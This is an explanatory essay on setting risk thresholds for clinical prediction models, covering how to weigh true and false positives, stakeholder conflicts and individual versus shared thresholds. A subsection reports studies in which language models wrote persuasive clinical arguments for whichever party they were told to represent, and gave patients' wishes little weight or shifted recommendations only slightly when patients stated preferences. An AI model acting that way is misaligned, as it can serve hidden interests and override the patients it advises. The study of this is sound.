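Mittman and colleagues took two thresholds from a published model of this kind. If only health counts, heparin does more good than harm once the risk of a clot reaches 0.3%. If money counts too, and a QALY is valued at $100,000, the threshold is 1.0%. It is higher because the hospital pays for the drug and nursing time for every patient treated, though few of them would have had a clot. At $50,000 per QALY, the same costs would count twice as much relative to health, which would raise the threshold to at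 most about 1.7%.

These models are hard for outsiders to check. Mittman and colleagues warn that clinicians who do not know or trust a model's structure are less likely to follow it. The heparin model includes a small loss of quality of life for the pain and possible complications of the injections. This loss applies to every patient, and with a condition this rare, *H* is so small that a slightly different guess at the loss could move the threshold a long way.

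### Health spending

Hospitals often have better data on money than on quality of life. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, posted in 2020 and later published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*) bases its weights entirely on spending. Its model predicts which patients admitted to Stanford Hospital's general medicine service will die within 12 months. An alert prompts doctors to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what care the patient would want if they became too ill to say.

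The weights are based on a randomized trial by Gade and colleagues of palliative care consultations in hospital. In the six months after discharge, patients who received usual care cost an average of $21,252 and patients who had a consultation cost $14,486, a difference of $6,766. The consultation cost $1,911, leaving a net saving of $4,855. Jung and colleagues adjusted these figures for inflation and added an estimate for patients who did not need planning.

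| Outcome | Utility | Source |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | −$37,085 | Usual care in the trial |
| True positive | −$28,613 | The same, less the net saving |
| True negative | −$11,646 | Average US health spending per person |
| False positive | −$14,970 | The true-negative figure plus the consultation |

A true positive looks worse than a false positive here, but only because the patient is sicker. *B* is 37,085 − 28,613 = $8,472 and *H* is 14,970 − 11,646 = $3,324. Jung and colleagues were comparing ways to organize the work and did not calculate a threshold, but their weights imply

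$$t = \frac{3324}{3324 + 8472} = 28\%$$

In other words, one needless planning conversation cancels 39% of the benefit of a useful one.

A simpler calculation gives the same threshold. Everyone who gets planning incurs its cost, but only cases bring the saving, so the threshold is the cost divided by the saving before that cost is subtracted, which is 1,911/6,766, or 28%. This calculation needs neither the inflation adjustment nor the true-negative figure. Leaving out the true-negative figure helps because it is questionable. It covers a year, whereas the trial's figures cover six months, and Jung and colleagues (2020) describe the same $11,646 in one part of their preprint as half the yearly spending of people in poor health and in another as average US spending.

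The two numbers that matter also have problems. The trial tested specialist palliative care teams in 2002 and 2003, but Stanford planned to have its general medicine doctors hold the conversations, which might save more or less than using specialist teams. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) uses a more similar trial, which was randomized and prompted clinicians at nine cancer practices to hold such conversations with high-risk patients.

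A hospital also could not simply apply 28% to the Stanford model's output. The model estimates the risk of death, but Jung and colleagues counted a patient as a case if an experienced palliative care nurse, after reading the chart, would not have been surprised if the patient died within a year. This was true of 29.2% of the patients. A 28% risk of dying may correspond to a quite different probability of being a case, and the formula uses the probability of being a case.

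### What a spending scale leaves out

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the real purpose of planning is care that fits the patient's wishes, and that later spending does not measure this. An early death even counts as a saving, because a patient who dies a week after discharge costs very little for the rest of the six months. Spending also does not show whether a patient chose to forgo treatment or wanted it and did not get it.

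One remedy is to add a dollar value for comfort and for having one's wishes followed. The values below are invented.

| Added value of planning | *B* | *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8,472 | $3,324 | 28% |
| $5,000 for a case | $13,472 | $3,324 | 20% |
| $10,000 for a case | $18,472 | $3,324 | 15% |
| $20,000 for a case | $28,472 | $3,324 | 10% |
| $10,000 for a case, $2,000 for a non-case | $18,472 | $1,324 | 7% |
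| $10,000 for a case, −$2,000 for a non-case | $18,472 | $5,324 | 22% |

The last two rows differ only in whether a healthier patient finds the conversation useful or upsetting, yet one threshold is three times the other. If non-cases valued the conversation at more than its $3,324 cost, *H* would be negative and the hospital should offer planning to everybody.

### Limited capacity and early discharge

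Jung and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much of the benefit would remain on a real ward. They simulated 5,000 days of admissions, about nine a day, by drawing repeatedly from 178 real patients. In the best case, where every patient with an alert gets planning, average spending is $17,701 per patient. It is about $19,100 if nobody gets planning, so the alerts save roughly $1,400 per admission.

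The simulation then added obstacles. If staff could complete planning for only one true positive a day, the hospital kept just under half of the best-case benefit. Each additional patient per day added less than the one before, and at five a day almost none of the benefit was lost. Early discharge also reduced the benefit, because 57% of stays lasted three days or less. The hospital kept 92% of the benefit if planning took one day on average, about 75% if it took two, and 62.5% if it took four. When 30% of suitable patients declined for reasons unrelated to their prognosis, it kept just under 75%.

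About 66% of the benefit remained when 10% of patients declined, there were three slots a day and planning took an average of two days to complete. Adding an outpatient clinic that reached half of the patients missed in hospital raised this to 76%. At every starting capacity, such a clinic increased the benefit more than one extra inpatient slot a day did.

These figures probably underestimate the effect of scarce staff time. The simulation capped the number of true positives who received planning but not the number of false positives. On a real ward, a conversation with a patient who does not need one would also use up a slot.

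Obstacles like these can change the weights as well as the total benefit. Suppose staff spend the full $3,324 on each patient with whom they start a conversation but finish in time for only three quarters of them, and an unfinished conversation saves nothing. The saving per case, before subtracting the cost, falls by a quarter, and the threshold rises from 28% to 38%.

### Asking doctors directly

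An analyst can skip the estimates and ask about the trade-off directly. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking how many men a doctor would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. An answer of 10 means accepting nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, which gives a threshold of 10%, while an answer of 20 gives a threshold of 5%.

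Vickers and colleagues ask only for a reasonable range of risk thresholds, and they give an example of how a urologist might defend 5% to 20% for biopsy. The urologist rejects thresholds below 5% for two reasons. Roughly 5% of 70-year-old men have aggressive cancer, so a lower threshold would mean biopsying nearly all of them, which doctors do not do. About 4% of biopsies also cause an infection, and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. The urologist stops at 20% because few patients seem likely to refuse a biopsy at a higher risk.

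Comparing the 4% infection rate with the risk of cancer assumes that an infection is as bad as a delayed cancer diagnosis. If an infection were a tenth as bad, the same comparison would support a minimum risk of only 0.4%. The argument about 70-year-olds relies on what doctors already do, so it gives no independent reason to think that current practice is right.

People's answers can also be unreliable. Mittman and colleagues asked the Cleveland doctors two versions of the same question. The doctors gave a median of 5% when asked what probability of a clot they considered high, and a median of 50 when asked how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. Preventing one clot per 50 patients means lowering each patient's risk by 2 percentage points. Heparin prevents only some clots, so the risk before treatment has to be higher than 2%. Dividing 2% by the 46% effectiveness stated in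 the 2026 paper gives 4.3%. The paper reports 5.4%, which matches the 37% effectiveness in an earlier version by Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024), also called *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*.

The medians agree well, but individual doctors' answers were inconsistent. In the earlier version, Mittman and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a doctor's two answers (−0.05). Answers to the second question ranged from 1 to 1,000 even after they removed answers of 2,000 and 1,000,000. The doctors' practice also didn't match their answers, since 61% of patients got heparin but only about 3% had a risk of 5.4% or more.

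A hospital can make the question more concrete by showing clinicians what each threshold would do. Yan and colleagues give the clinical team the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds. The team then picks one, which reveals something about its weights. In Yan and colleagues' hypothetical model of the risk of death, lowering the threshold from 0.586 to 0.192 adds 115 true positives and 307 false ones, so a team that prefers 0.192 accepts about 2.7 false alerts for each extra case. The same team should also accept 0.182, which adds another 8 true positives and only 18 false ones. Clinicians would be more likely to notice this if the table listed the extra alerts at each step as well as the totals.

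### Gambles, choices and regret

Economists and psychologists have developed more formal ways to ask. In a standard gamble, a person faces an imaginary choice between living with a health outcome for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *q* and otherwise kills immediately. The researcher varies *q* until the person considers the two options equally good, and that *q* is the utility of the outcome. If a patient's utilities are 0.70 for a false negative, 0.90 for a true positive, 0.98 for a false positive and 1 for a true negative, then *B* is 0.20, *H* is 0.02 and the threshold is 9%.

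The gamble works best for serious outcomes, because few people can reliably tell whether they would accept a 2% or a 4% risk of death to avoid a needless test. That difference affects the threshold. If the patient had answered 0.96 for the false positive, the threshold would have been 17%. Some people refuse any risk of death to escape a minor harm, which makes both *H* and the threshold zero.

A discrete choice experiment measures preferences without asking participants to imagine gambling with their lives. They choose repeatedly between two options, such as an alert system that misses 10 patients and sends 160 false alerts and another that misses 17 and sends 77. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature influenced the choices. If one more missed patient puts people off 15 times as much as one more false alert, the exchange rate is 1/15 and the threshold is about 6%. The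 answers depend on what the researcher chose to describe. If the question mentions only "a false alarm", people who have never had a needless biopsy may give it little weight. Some participants also simplify the task by considering only one feature.

In regret-based methods, decision-makers rate how much they would regret each error. A doctor might rate the regret of failing to treat a sick patient at 80 out of 100, and that of treating a healthy one at 20. The threshold for treatment is then 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. This is quick, and it reflects that people care about being responsible for an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. But a doctor's regret may include fear of a lawsuit or of a colleague's disapproval, which a hospital might not want to build into an alert. Patients and clinicians can also give different answers with any of these methods.

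### Learning the threshold from what clinicians do

Researchers can look at whom doctors treat instead of asking the doctors. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, did this for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks and strokes. They studied 4,705 Stanford primary care patients who had a cholesterol test between 2009 and 2013 and had neither diabetes nor a history of heart disease or stroke caused by clogged arteries. Doctors prescribed a statin to 1,045 of them (22.2%) within 180 days.

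For each patient, the researchers calculated the 10-year risk of such disease with the pooled cohort equations, a standard American formula from 2013. They then fitted a curve to the probability of getting a statin at each level of risk:

$$P(\text{statin}) = \text{logistic}\big(b_1 \log(\text{risk}) + b_2\big)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the data determine *b*₁ and *b*₂. The researchers took two thresholds from the curve. The probability of treatment reached 50%, where doctors as a group were evenly split, at a risk of 23.0%, and 22.2%, the overall treatment rate, at a risk of 3.6%. Among 23,291 patients seen after the equations came out, the thresholds were 23.7% and 3.9%, so practice had hardly changed.

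Patel and colleagues conclude that doctors' behaviour broadly agreed with the later guideline, which has cut-offs at 5%, 7.5% and 20%. The 23% figure is close to 20%, but 3.6% and 23% are so far apart that almost any sensible guideline would fall near one or between them. As weights, 3.6% corresponds to accepting about 27 needless prescriptions for each useful one, and 23% to accepting about 3. Only the 50% point has an interpretation in decision theory, as Patel and colleagues note, because the overall treatment rate does not show where anyone was indifferent.

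Even the 50% point is a rough guide. The published figures imply that about a third of patients with a 7.5% risk got a statin, as did about a tenth of those with a 1% risk. Such a slow rise suggests that much besides this risk score influenced the decision. Doctors before 2013 could not have used the new equations, and the guidelines of the time recommended aiming for cholesterol targets. The 23% therefore reflects other rules, patients' refusals and individual habits.

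The heparin data have a similar problem. Mittman and colleagues put the 50% point at a clot risk of 1.25%, and only 26% of patients were above it, yet 61% of all patients got heparin. Even if doctors treated everyone above 1.25%, they must also have treated almost half of the patients below it, so 1.25% is a doubtful measure of how they weighed clots against bleeds.

### The circularity objection

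A hospital buys a prediction model because it thinks current decisions could be better. If it takes the threshold from those decisions, the model may repeat the faults the hospital wanted to correct. Patel and colleagues accept that this could happen. Doctors may not know the latest evidence, may undertreat a particular group, or may often misdiagnose patients, and a hospital that adopts their threshold could make these faults official policy.

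How much damage this does depends on where current practice goes wrong. *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care* uses a framework that separates a clinician's judgment of the risk from the threshold at which the clinician acts, both of which affect behaviour. Suppose the staff on the invented ward want to act at a 10% risk of deterioration but underestimate every risk by half. They will act only when the true risk reaches 20%, so a researcher who uses a calibrated model to infer their threshold from their behaviour will get 20%. Setting the alerts to 20% would reproduce the staff's misjudgment, though correcting such misjudgments is the main reason to have a model. The ward would lose as much as it would from the software update that halved every predicted risk.

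If the staff's errors are random instead, so that they overestimate some patients' risks and underestimate others', the objection is weaker. A learned threshold may then be close to the one they intend, and the model can still improve care by ranking patients more accurately. A researcher who sees only the decisions cannot tell these two situations apart. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) cite evidence that doctors often misjudge individual patients' risks and that the thresholds they state do not match the ones they use. They consider thresholds more promising for comparing doctors with each other, or with a proposed standard, than for telling doctors what to do.

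Existing alerts can make the problem worse. In Mittman and colleagues' earlier data, doctors who used a risk calculator gave heparin to 48% of their patients, and those who skipped it gave it to 76%. The calculator labelled patients high-risk at 0.75%, and the learned threshold was 0.55%. Doctors chose whether to use the calculator, so it may not explain the whole difference. But a threshold learned from its users' decisions partly reflects the cutoff its designers picked. The predicted risks can be circular too. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, warn that a model may learn to predict what clinicians are about to do and offer no new insight into the patient.

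Patel and colleagues reply that a learned threshold is useful as a reference point. If doctors currently act at 23% and a hospital proposes alerts at 7.5%, the hospital knows how large a change it is requesting and can explain it. The same method can show whether doctors use different thresholds for different groups of patients, although a model that underestimates one group's risk would create a false difference. After launch, the hospital can repeat the calculation to see whether practice has changed. It can also compare the alerts with the exchange rate observed in usual care to see whether they improve on it.

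The reply justifies measuring current practice, but not treating the result as correct. A hospital that wants to use a learned threshold for its alerts needs a separate reason to think its doctors weigh the outcomes well, such as agreement with an estimate from trial data.

### From uncertain weights to a range of thresholds

None of these methods gives exact values, so an honest analysis ends with a range. The lowest plausible threshold combines the lowest *H* with the highest *B*, and the highest combines the highest *H* with the lowest *B*:

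$$t_{low} = \frac{H_{low}}{H_{low} + B_{high}} \qquad t_{high} = \frac{H_{high}}{H_{high} + B_{low}}$$

The threshold for advance care planning lies between 24% and 32% if *B* and *H* could each be wrong by 10%, and between 9% and 61% if each could be wrong by a factor of two.

An analyst should vary the cost of planning and the saving it brings, since those are the quantities in doubt. Jung and colleagues instead varied each of their four utilities by 10% and found that the best achievable average spending ranged from $15,800 to $19,300 per patient. The same changes have a much larger effect on *B* and *H*, which are small differences between large numbers. *B* could be anywhere from about $1,900 to $15,000 and *H* from about $660 to $6,000, so the threshold could be anything from 4% to 76%. This range greatly overstates the real uncertainty, because a mistake in the true-negative figure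 carries over to the false-positive figure and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

A wide range of reasonable thresholds is not always a problem. For heparin, Mittman and colleagues consider any threshold from 0.9% to 1.5% reasonable. Raising it from the bottom to the top of that range cuts the share of patients labelled high-risk from 35% to 19%, but the expected number of clots and bleeds rises only from 15.7 to 16.3 per 1,000. A hospital could reasonably choose a threshold within that range based on staff time or cost.

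If a hospital must choose a single threshold, it should average the weights, not the thresholds. Suppose that *H* is 1 and that *B* is equally likely to be 4 or 19. The expected gain from acting, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, depends on the average value of *B*, which is 11.5, so the best threshold is 1/(1 + 11.5), or 8%. Averaging the two corresponding thresholds, 20% and 5%, would give 12.5%, which is too high because failing to act on a true positive loses more if *B* is 19. This calculation suits uncertainty about a fact, such as how well a treatment works, but it does not settle a disagreement between people who value the outcomes differently.

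## Whose values should the weights express?

People who agree on the facts about a treatment can still want different thresholds, because the same alert brings them different gains and losses. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, observes that patients, clinicians, health systems, insurers, manufacturers and governments often want different things, and that these differences grew once someone other than the patient was paying.

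### What each party gains and loses

In an invented example, a model prompts a $1,000 scan for cancer. Finding a cancer early gives the patient half a year of healthy life, worth $50,000 at $100,000 a year, and saves the insurer $5,000 on later treatment. Every scan costs the patient $500, counting a lost day and some worry. The doctor spends $50 worth of time on each alert, and after a missed cancer faces a 5% chance of a complaint or lawsuit that would cost $50,000 in time, distress and reputation. The hospital makes a $300 profit on each scan.

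| Party | *B* | *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured patient | $49,500 | $500 | 1% |
| Doctor | $2,450 | $50 | 2% |
| Insurer | $4,000 | $1,000 | 20% |
| Hospital paid per scan | $300 or more | −$300 | None: scan everyone |
| Public | $53,500 | $1,500 | 2.7% |

The public's row is the sum of the patient's and the insurer's gains and losses, assuming the price of the scan equals its true cost. It is close to the patient's row because health is by far the largest item.

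The insurer's threshold is 20 times the patient's, although neither has made a mistake. With a false negative, the patient loses half a year of healthy life, while the insurer only faces a larger bill, which a competitor may end up paying. If half the patients change insurers before the savings arrive, the insurer's *B* falls to $1,500 and its threshold rises to 40%. The hospital earns money from a false positive but not from a true negative. If it received a fixed yearly sum for each patient instead of a fee for each scan, it would bear the costs itself and its threshold would move towards the insurer's.

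Blame falls mainly on missed cases. A patient whose cancer was missed has an injury and a record of who saw them, while a patient who had a needless scan rarely has a lasting injury. An alert can make this worse for the doctor, because the record then shows that the software flagged the patient and nobody acted. If that doubled the chance of a claim to 10%, the doctor's threshold for ordering a scan would fall from 2% to 1%, even though the scan's effect on health would be the same. Doctors may also depart from a recommendation because of their patient's values. Legal scholars are still working out who is liable when they do, as Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) note in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*.

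A hospital has good reason to leave fear of blame out of the weights, since including it would expose patients to extra scans for the doctor's protection. But doctors will still feel that fear, so the hospital also needs to back those who follow its threshold and miss a case. The insurer's costs are harder to dismiss, because the sums are very large and could pay for somebody else's care. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics, says that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorize care could redirect billions of dollars.

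### How many false positives people accept

In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 72 hospital outpatients over 55 and 50 professionals, including surgeons, radiologists, nurses and radiographers, how they would trade off true and false positives. The test was CT colonography, which scans the bowel for cancer and polyps (growths that can become cancerous). A positive scan leads to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. The researchers told the patients that 1 colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel.

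Participants chose repeatedly between a standard scan and an "enhanced" one that detected another 10% of the cancers or polyps but gave more false positives. The researchers looked for the point at which each person went back to the standard scan.

| Group and target | False positives accepted per extra detection (median) | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, cancer | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| Professionals, cancer | 1,250 | 0.08% |
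| Patients, polyps | 22 | 4.3% |
| Professionals, polyps | 6 | 14% |

(The polyp counts apply the rise in false positives to everyone screened. Applied only to people without polyps, they would be 16.5 and 4.5, and the thresholds 5.7% and 18%.)

The patients' figure for cancer is the highest the survey offered. At that level, 27 of the 72 patients (38%) and 3 of the 50 professionals still preferred the enhanced scan, so we don't know the most needless colonoscopies they would accept to find one more cancer. At the stated perforation rate, 4,250 needless colonoscopies would perforate eight or nine bowels to find one more cancer, which treatment might not cure. The professionals' figure implies two or three perforations.

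Taken literally, the patients' answer is also a reason not to have the scan at all. At the study's cancer rate of 0.2%, sending everyone straight to colonoscopy would find the cancers that the standard scan misses, with about 3,160 needless colonoscopies for each one. Going by their answers, the typical patient should accept that trade-off, but the typical professional should refuse it. Probably few of the patients had this in mind. Among people who would accept any number of false positives for cancer, about a third changed their answer when the researchers showed them extra information about the harms.

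Even so, the gap between the groups is probably real. The patients were willing to pay more than the professionals for better detection of cancer, typically £201–500 against £101–200, although their incomes were much lower. The professionals may have been thinking of complications they had seen. They also could not be sued over a survey answer, so their figures may be higher than the thresholds they would use at work.

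Surveys of breast screening also find a high tolerance for false positives. Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies for the panel that writes Canada's screening guidelines. They concluded, with low certainty, that most women accept at least a few hundred false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer, and 10 to 15 that lead to a biopsy. The studies did not test for an upper limit.

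The review also lets us check that answer against the effects on health. Pillay and colleagues put the loss from a false positive at 0.03 to 0.04 on the quality-of-life scale used for QALYs. If that loss lasted a year, 300 false positives would add up to a loss of about ten years of healthy life, so accepting them to prevent one death is reasonable if doing so saves at least that much. If it lasted a month, the total loss would be less than one year.

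Studies disagree about how long the loss lasts. In *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 Norwegian women with false positives 18 months after screening and found that 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose mammogram had been negative. Seven of the 126 called the false positive the worst thing that had ever happened to them, but 98% would go for screening again. According to the *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, two later European studies found psychological effects after three years, while an American study found that the anxiety had gone within a year.

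The same review describes a choice experiment with 1,018 European women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is six or seven false positives per cancer, compared with thousands in the bowel study. The gap arises because the women were judging the ratio they were offered, not because they were hundreds of times less tolerant of false positives than the outpatients. If a hospital takes its threshold from such a survey, that threshold will partly reflect which question the researchers chose to ask.

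Boone and colleagues ask whose weights an evaluation should use but don't answer. Professionals know more about what the tests do, but the public undergoes and pays for them. Expertise, such as knowing how often colonoscopy perforates the bowel, helps in estimating *H*, but it doesn't entitle a radiologist to decide how much a patient should dread cancer.

### Language models that take sides

A prediction model usually has a threshold that someone can look up, even if nobody has justified it. Patients and clinicians now also get advice from language models, and how these models weight true and false positives and negatives can only be inferred from what they recommend.

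Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height whose growth hormone peaks at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test. The American reference value is above 10 and many other countries use 7, so his result is low in the United States but normal in those countries. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections for a couple of centimetres at best. The researchers gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4 in three separate sessions. It requested treatment in a letter to the insurer as a hormone specialist, refused it as the insurer, and advised against the injections in an affectionate letter to the boy as his parents. His bones were as mature as a 15-year-old's, and GPT-4 cited this as a reason to hurry in the specialist's letter and as a sign of normal growth in the insurer's.

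This is weaker evidence about the model's own values than it appears, because the prompts instructed the model to request treatment in the first session and to discourage it in the third. Only the insurer's prompt left the decision open. But the case does show that a model can write a respectable clinical argument for any party's threshold, so a patient can't tell from the quality of the argument whose interests shaped it.

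In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) tested what models do when nobody tells them whose side to take. According to Harvard Magazine, he decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 simulated pairs, then gave the same choices to GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three did well on easy pairs but agreed with him much less when both patients were acutely ill. After being shown samples of his decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more and Claude agreed with him less.

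One doctor's choices are a narrow standard. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect such decisions from professionals and lay people of many backgrounds. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, says the project measures how models respond to medical dilemmas by default and how far people can change those responses.

In a larger test that also involved Kohane, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will, each with two medically reasonable options. They put the dilemmas once to 25 American physicians and ten times to each of 12 language models. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each physician or model gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and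 being fair to others.

In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, including many that split the physicians. Eight of the 12 models were within the range of individual physicians, but the other four gave the patient's wishes only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The comparison between models and physicians is more reliable than the exact percentages. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the models' ranking by distance from the physicians mostly held, but the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. The physicians were also volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals.

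None of these weights measures how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive, but the finding also applies to thresholds. If 25 doctors each use their own threshold, a patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another. If a hospital installs one model with one threshold, that threshold applies to every patient, and a second opinion from the same software doesn't help.

A model could avoid this by adapting to each patient. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" to two case descriptions and asked four language models to make a recommendation and rate how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. When a preference was stated, all four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their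 ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. For one model, more than a third of the shifts that Basu could check did not go the way the patient wanted. This was a pilot with two cases, the models rated their own recommendations, and their developers have since released newer models. The results are still a reason to check what a model recommends rather than how sympathetically it explains itself.

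Several researchers want such defaults disclosed. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announced a paper led by Kohane that proposes labels for the values in clinical AI. Basu compares them to nutrition labels and argues that they must cover each medical field separately, because GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive about the heart patient than about the cancer patient. A label for a risk model with a threshold would be much easier to write. It could give the action, the threshold, who chose the threshold, and the exchange rate it implies.

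### One threshold for everyone, or one for each patient

Many hospitals take a single threshold from a guideline or a committee. A committee can study the evidence on benefits and harms more carefully than a busy doctor can, and it can keep the insurer's and the hospital's finances from deciding individual cases. Patients with the same risk get the same response, however well they argue their case. If something goes wrong, people can review the decision and identify who made it.

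The objection to a committee setting the weights is that patients differ in ways an average cannot reflect. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns of a return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient. An algorithm may recommend the option that maximizes life expectancy to a patient who would rather have less pain.

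The invented ward shows roughly how much patients lose when they all share one threshold. Suppose some patients have an exchange rate of 1/19, for which the best threshold is 5%, and others have a rate of 1/4, for which it is 20%. At a common threshold of 10%, alerts are worth 28.9 true positives per 1,000 patients to the first group, compared with 31.6 at its best threshold, and 13.8 to the second, compared with 16.3. Both groups lose a little, but setting the threshold to suit one group is far worse for the other. At 20%, alerts are worth only 20.8 to the first group, and at 5% they are worth nothing to the second.

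A compromise is tolerable when people's weights vary moderately. It fails when they vary as much as in the ovarian tumour survey, where clinicians gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and when the action is as serious as surgery. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) presents the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors' case for individual thresholds. They want patients to fill in a short questionnaire before a scan. It might ask how far they agree that an undetected cancer worries them more than complications from an operation on a harmless growth. Software could turn the answers into a personal threshold, or it could show the doctor the probability and let them apply the patient's wishes. Creel and her co-authors prefer to keep the doctor in the decision, as did the patients they consulted.

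Turning an attitude into a number is the difficult step. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who is averse to treatment might have a threshold of 90%. At that threshold, one needless procedure would be as bad as nine useful ones are good (an exchange rate of 9), and a patient with an 85% chance of cancer would get no follow-up. Some people might want that, perhaps because they are frail or would refuse treatment anyway, but agreeing with a statement about avoiding surgery doesn't show that they do. In the bowel study, a third of those who would accept any number of false positives changed their answer after seeing more about the harms, so a questionnaire should explain the consequences first and then show patients what their answers would lead to.

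Individual thresholds also work best when the patient bears most of the harm. A woman deciding about surgery on her own ovary bears nearly all of it. But the 38% of patients who would accept any number of needless colonoscopies would use appointments that other people need, so a health service can't allocate those appointments based on these patients' preference for a threshold near zero alone.

A third arrangement is a published default that patients and clinicians can change. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that building AI is an opportunity to state the values behind decisions, which doctors have often left unspoken. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, proposes that a threshold should come with a statement of what happens above and below it, how many errors of each kind are acceptable, and whether the action is reversible.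 Clinicians should be able to override the threshold, and the hospital should record and study the overrides, since patterns in them may reveal patients' preferences that the designers missed.

Even if patients can change a default threshold, the hospital still has to decide whose values it should express. Many patients will never change it, because they have no settled view or because nobody tells them they can, so the hospital has to justify the default as if it were fixed. The advantage over a fixed threshold is that a default that is wrong for one patient can later be changed for that patient.

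### When nobody can be asked

Individual thresholds are hardest to apply in emergencies. A deterioration alert may concern a patient who is confused, sedated or asleep. CHARTwatch, the Toronto early warning system, also recalculates every patient's risk each hour, and staff cannot discuss exchange rates with patients each time. A system that relies on patients' answers therefore still needs a default threshold for when there is no answer, and somebody has to choose it.

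A fixed threshold and a changeable default both pass this test easily, but the default has an advantage if patients could state their wishes earlier. For a patient who decided when admitted not to go to intensive care, an alert meant to speed up a transfer there has almost no benefit, while an alert that brings a doctor to relieve breathlessness may have a large one. The hospital can choose the action using what is already in the record, without giving the patient a questionnaire at night.

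When a patient has left no instructions, the emergency threshold should depend partly on whether staff can undo the action. They can check a pulse or start a drip, and stop if the patient or a relative objects. If they miss the deterioration, the patient may no longer be able to say what they want. This supports a low threshold for reversible actions, but not for an operation.

### Different thresholds for different groups

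If *B* or *H* differs between groups of patients, the formula gives them different thresholds. Doctors already accept this in many cases. In the heparin study, patients at high risk of bleeding did not receive the drug, whatever their risk of a clot. An unnecessary ovarian operation may leave a premenopausal woman infertile. If that doubled *H* from 5 to 10 in the ADNEX example, her threshold would be 11% instead of 6%. If her risk were between those two figures, using 6% for the sake of equality would subject her to surgery that does her more harm than good on average.

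Separate thresholds can therefore be defended on the grounds that patients have an equal claim to care that benefits them, which may require different thresholds. The argument against them is strongest when bad care causes the difference in benefit. Suppose that *B* is 9 and *H* is 1 for most patients, but one neighbourhood's hospital responds to alerts so slowly that *B* is only 4. The formula raises that hospital's threshold from 10% to 20%. With the invented ward's figures, its patients would get 45 alerts per 1,000 instead of 110, and 22 true positives instead of 33. The higher threshold makes sense for tonight's shift, when nobody can speed up the response. As a policy, however, it gives the worst-served patients fewer alerts because their care is bad, and it makes the slow response less visible.

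Preferences are also a poor basis for setting different thresholds for different groups. In the bowel study, the people who would accept any number of false positives were older and less educated than the others. A hospital that gave older or less educated people a lower threshold for that reason would send them for more colonoscopies because of what similar people had said in a study, possibly without understanding the harms. Pillay and colleagues found that women in their 40s vary, perhaps substantially, in how they weigh the benefits and harms of screening, so asking each woman is fairer than guessing from her age.

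Some people judge fairness by error rates instead, and want the same sensitivity in every group. A common threshold rarely achieves this. Suppose a second ward of 1,000 patients has 20 cases, and a calibrated model with a 10% threshold catches 8 (40%), compared with 66% on the first ward. Lowering the second ward's threshold to 4% catches 5 more cases, which raises sensitivity to 65%, but adds 75 false positives. At an exchange rate of 1/9, those false positives offset 8.3 true positives, more than the 5 gained, so the change leaves the second ward worse off by its own patients' weights.

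That calculation does not make the inequality acceptable. A patient who deteriorates on the second ward is much less likely to get an alert, and may reasonably object that the hospital bought a model that works better for other people. The better remedy is to improve the predictions for that ward, perhaps with more data from similar patients, because a model that separates cases from non-cases more clearly can catch more cases without the extra false positives.

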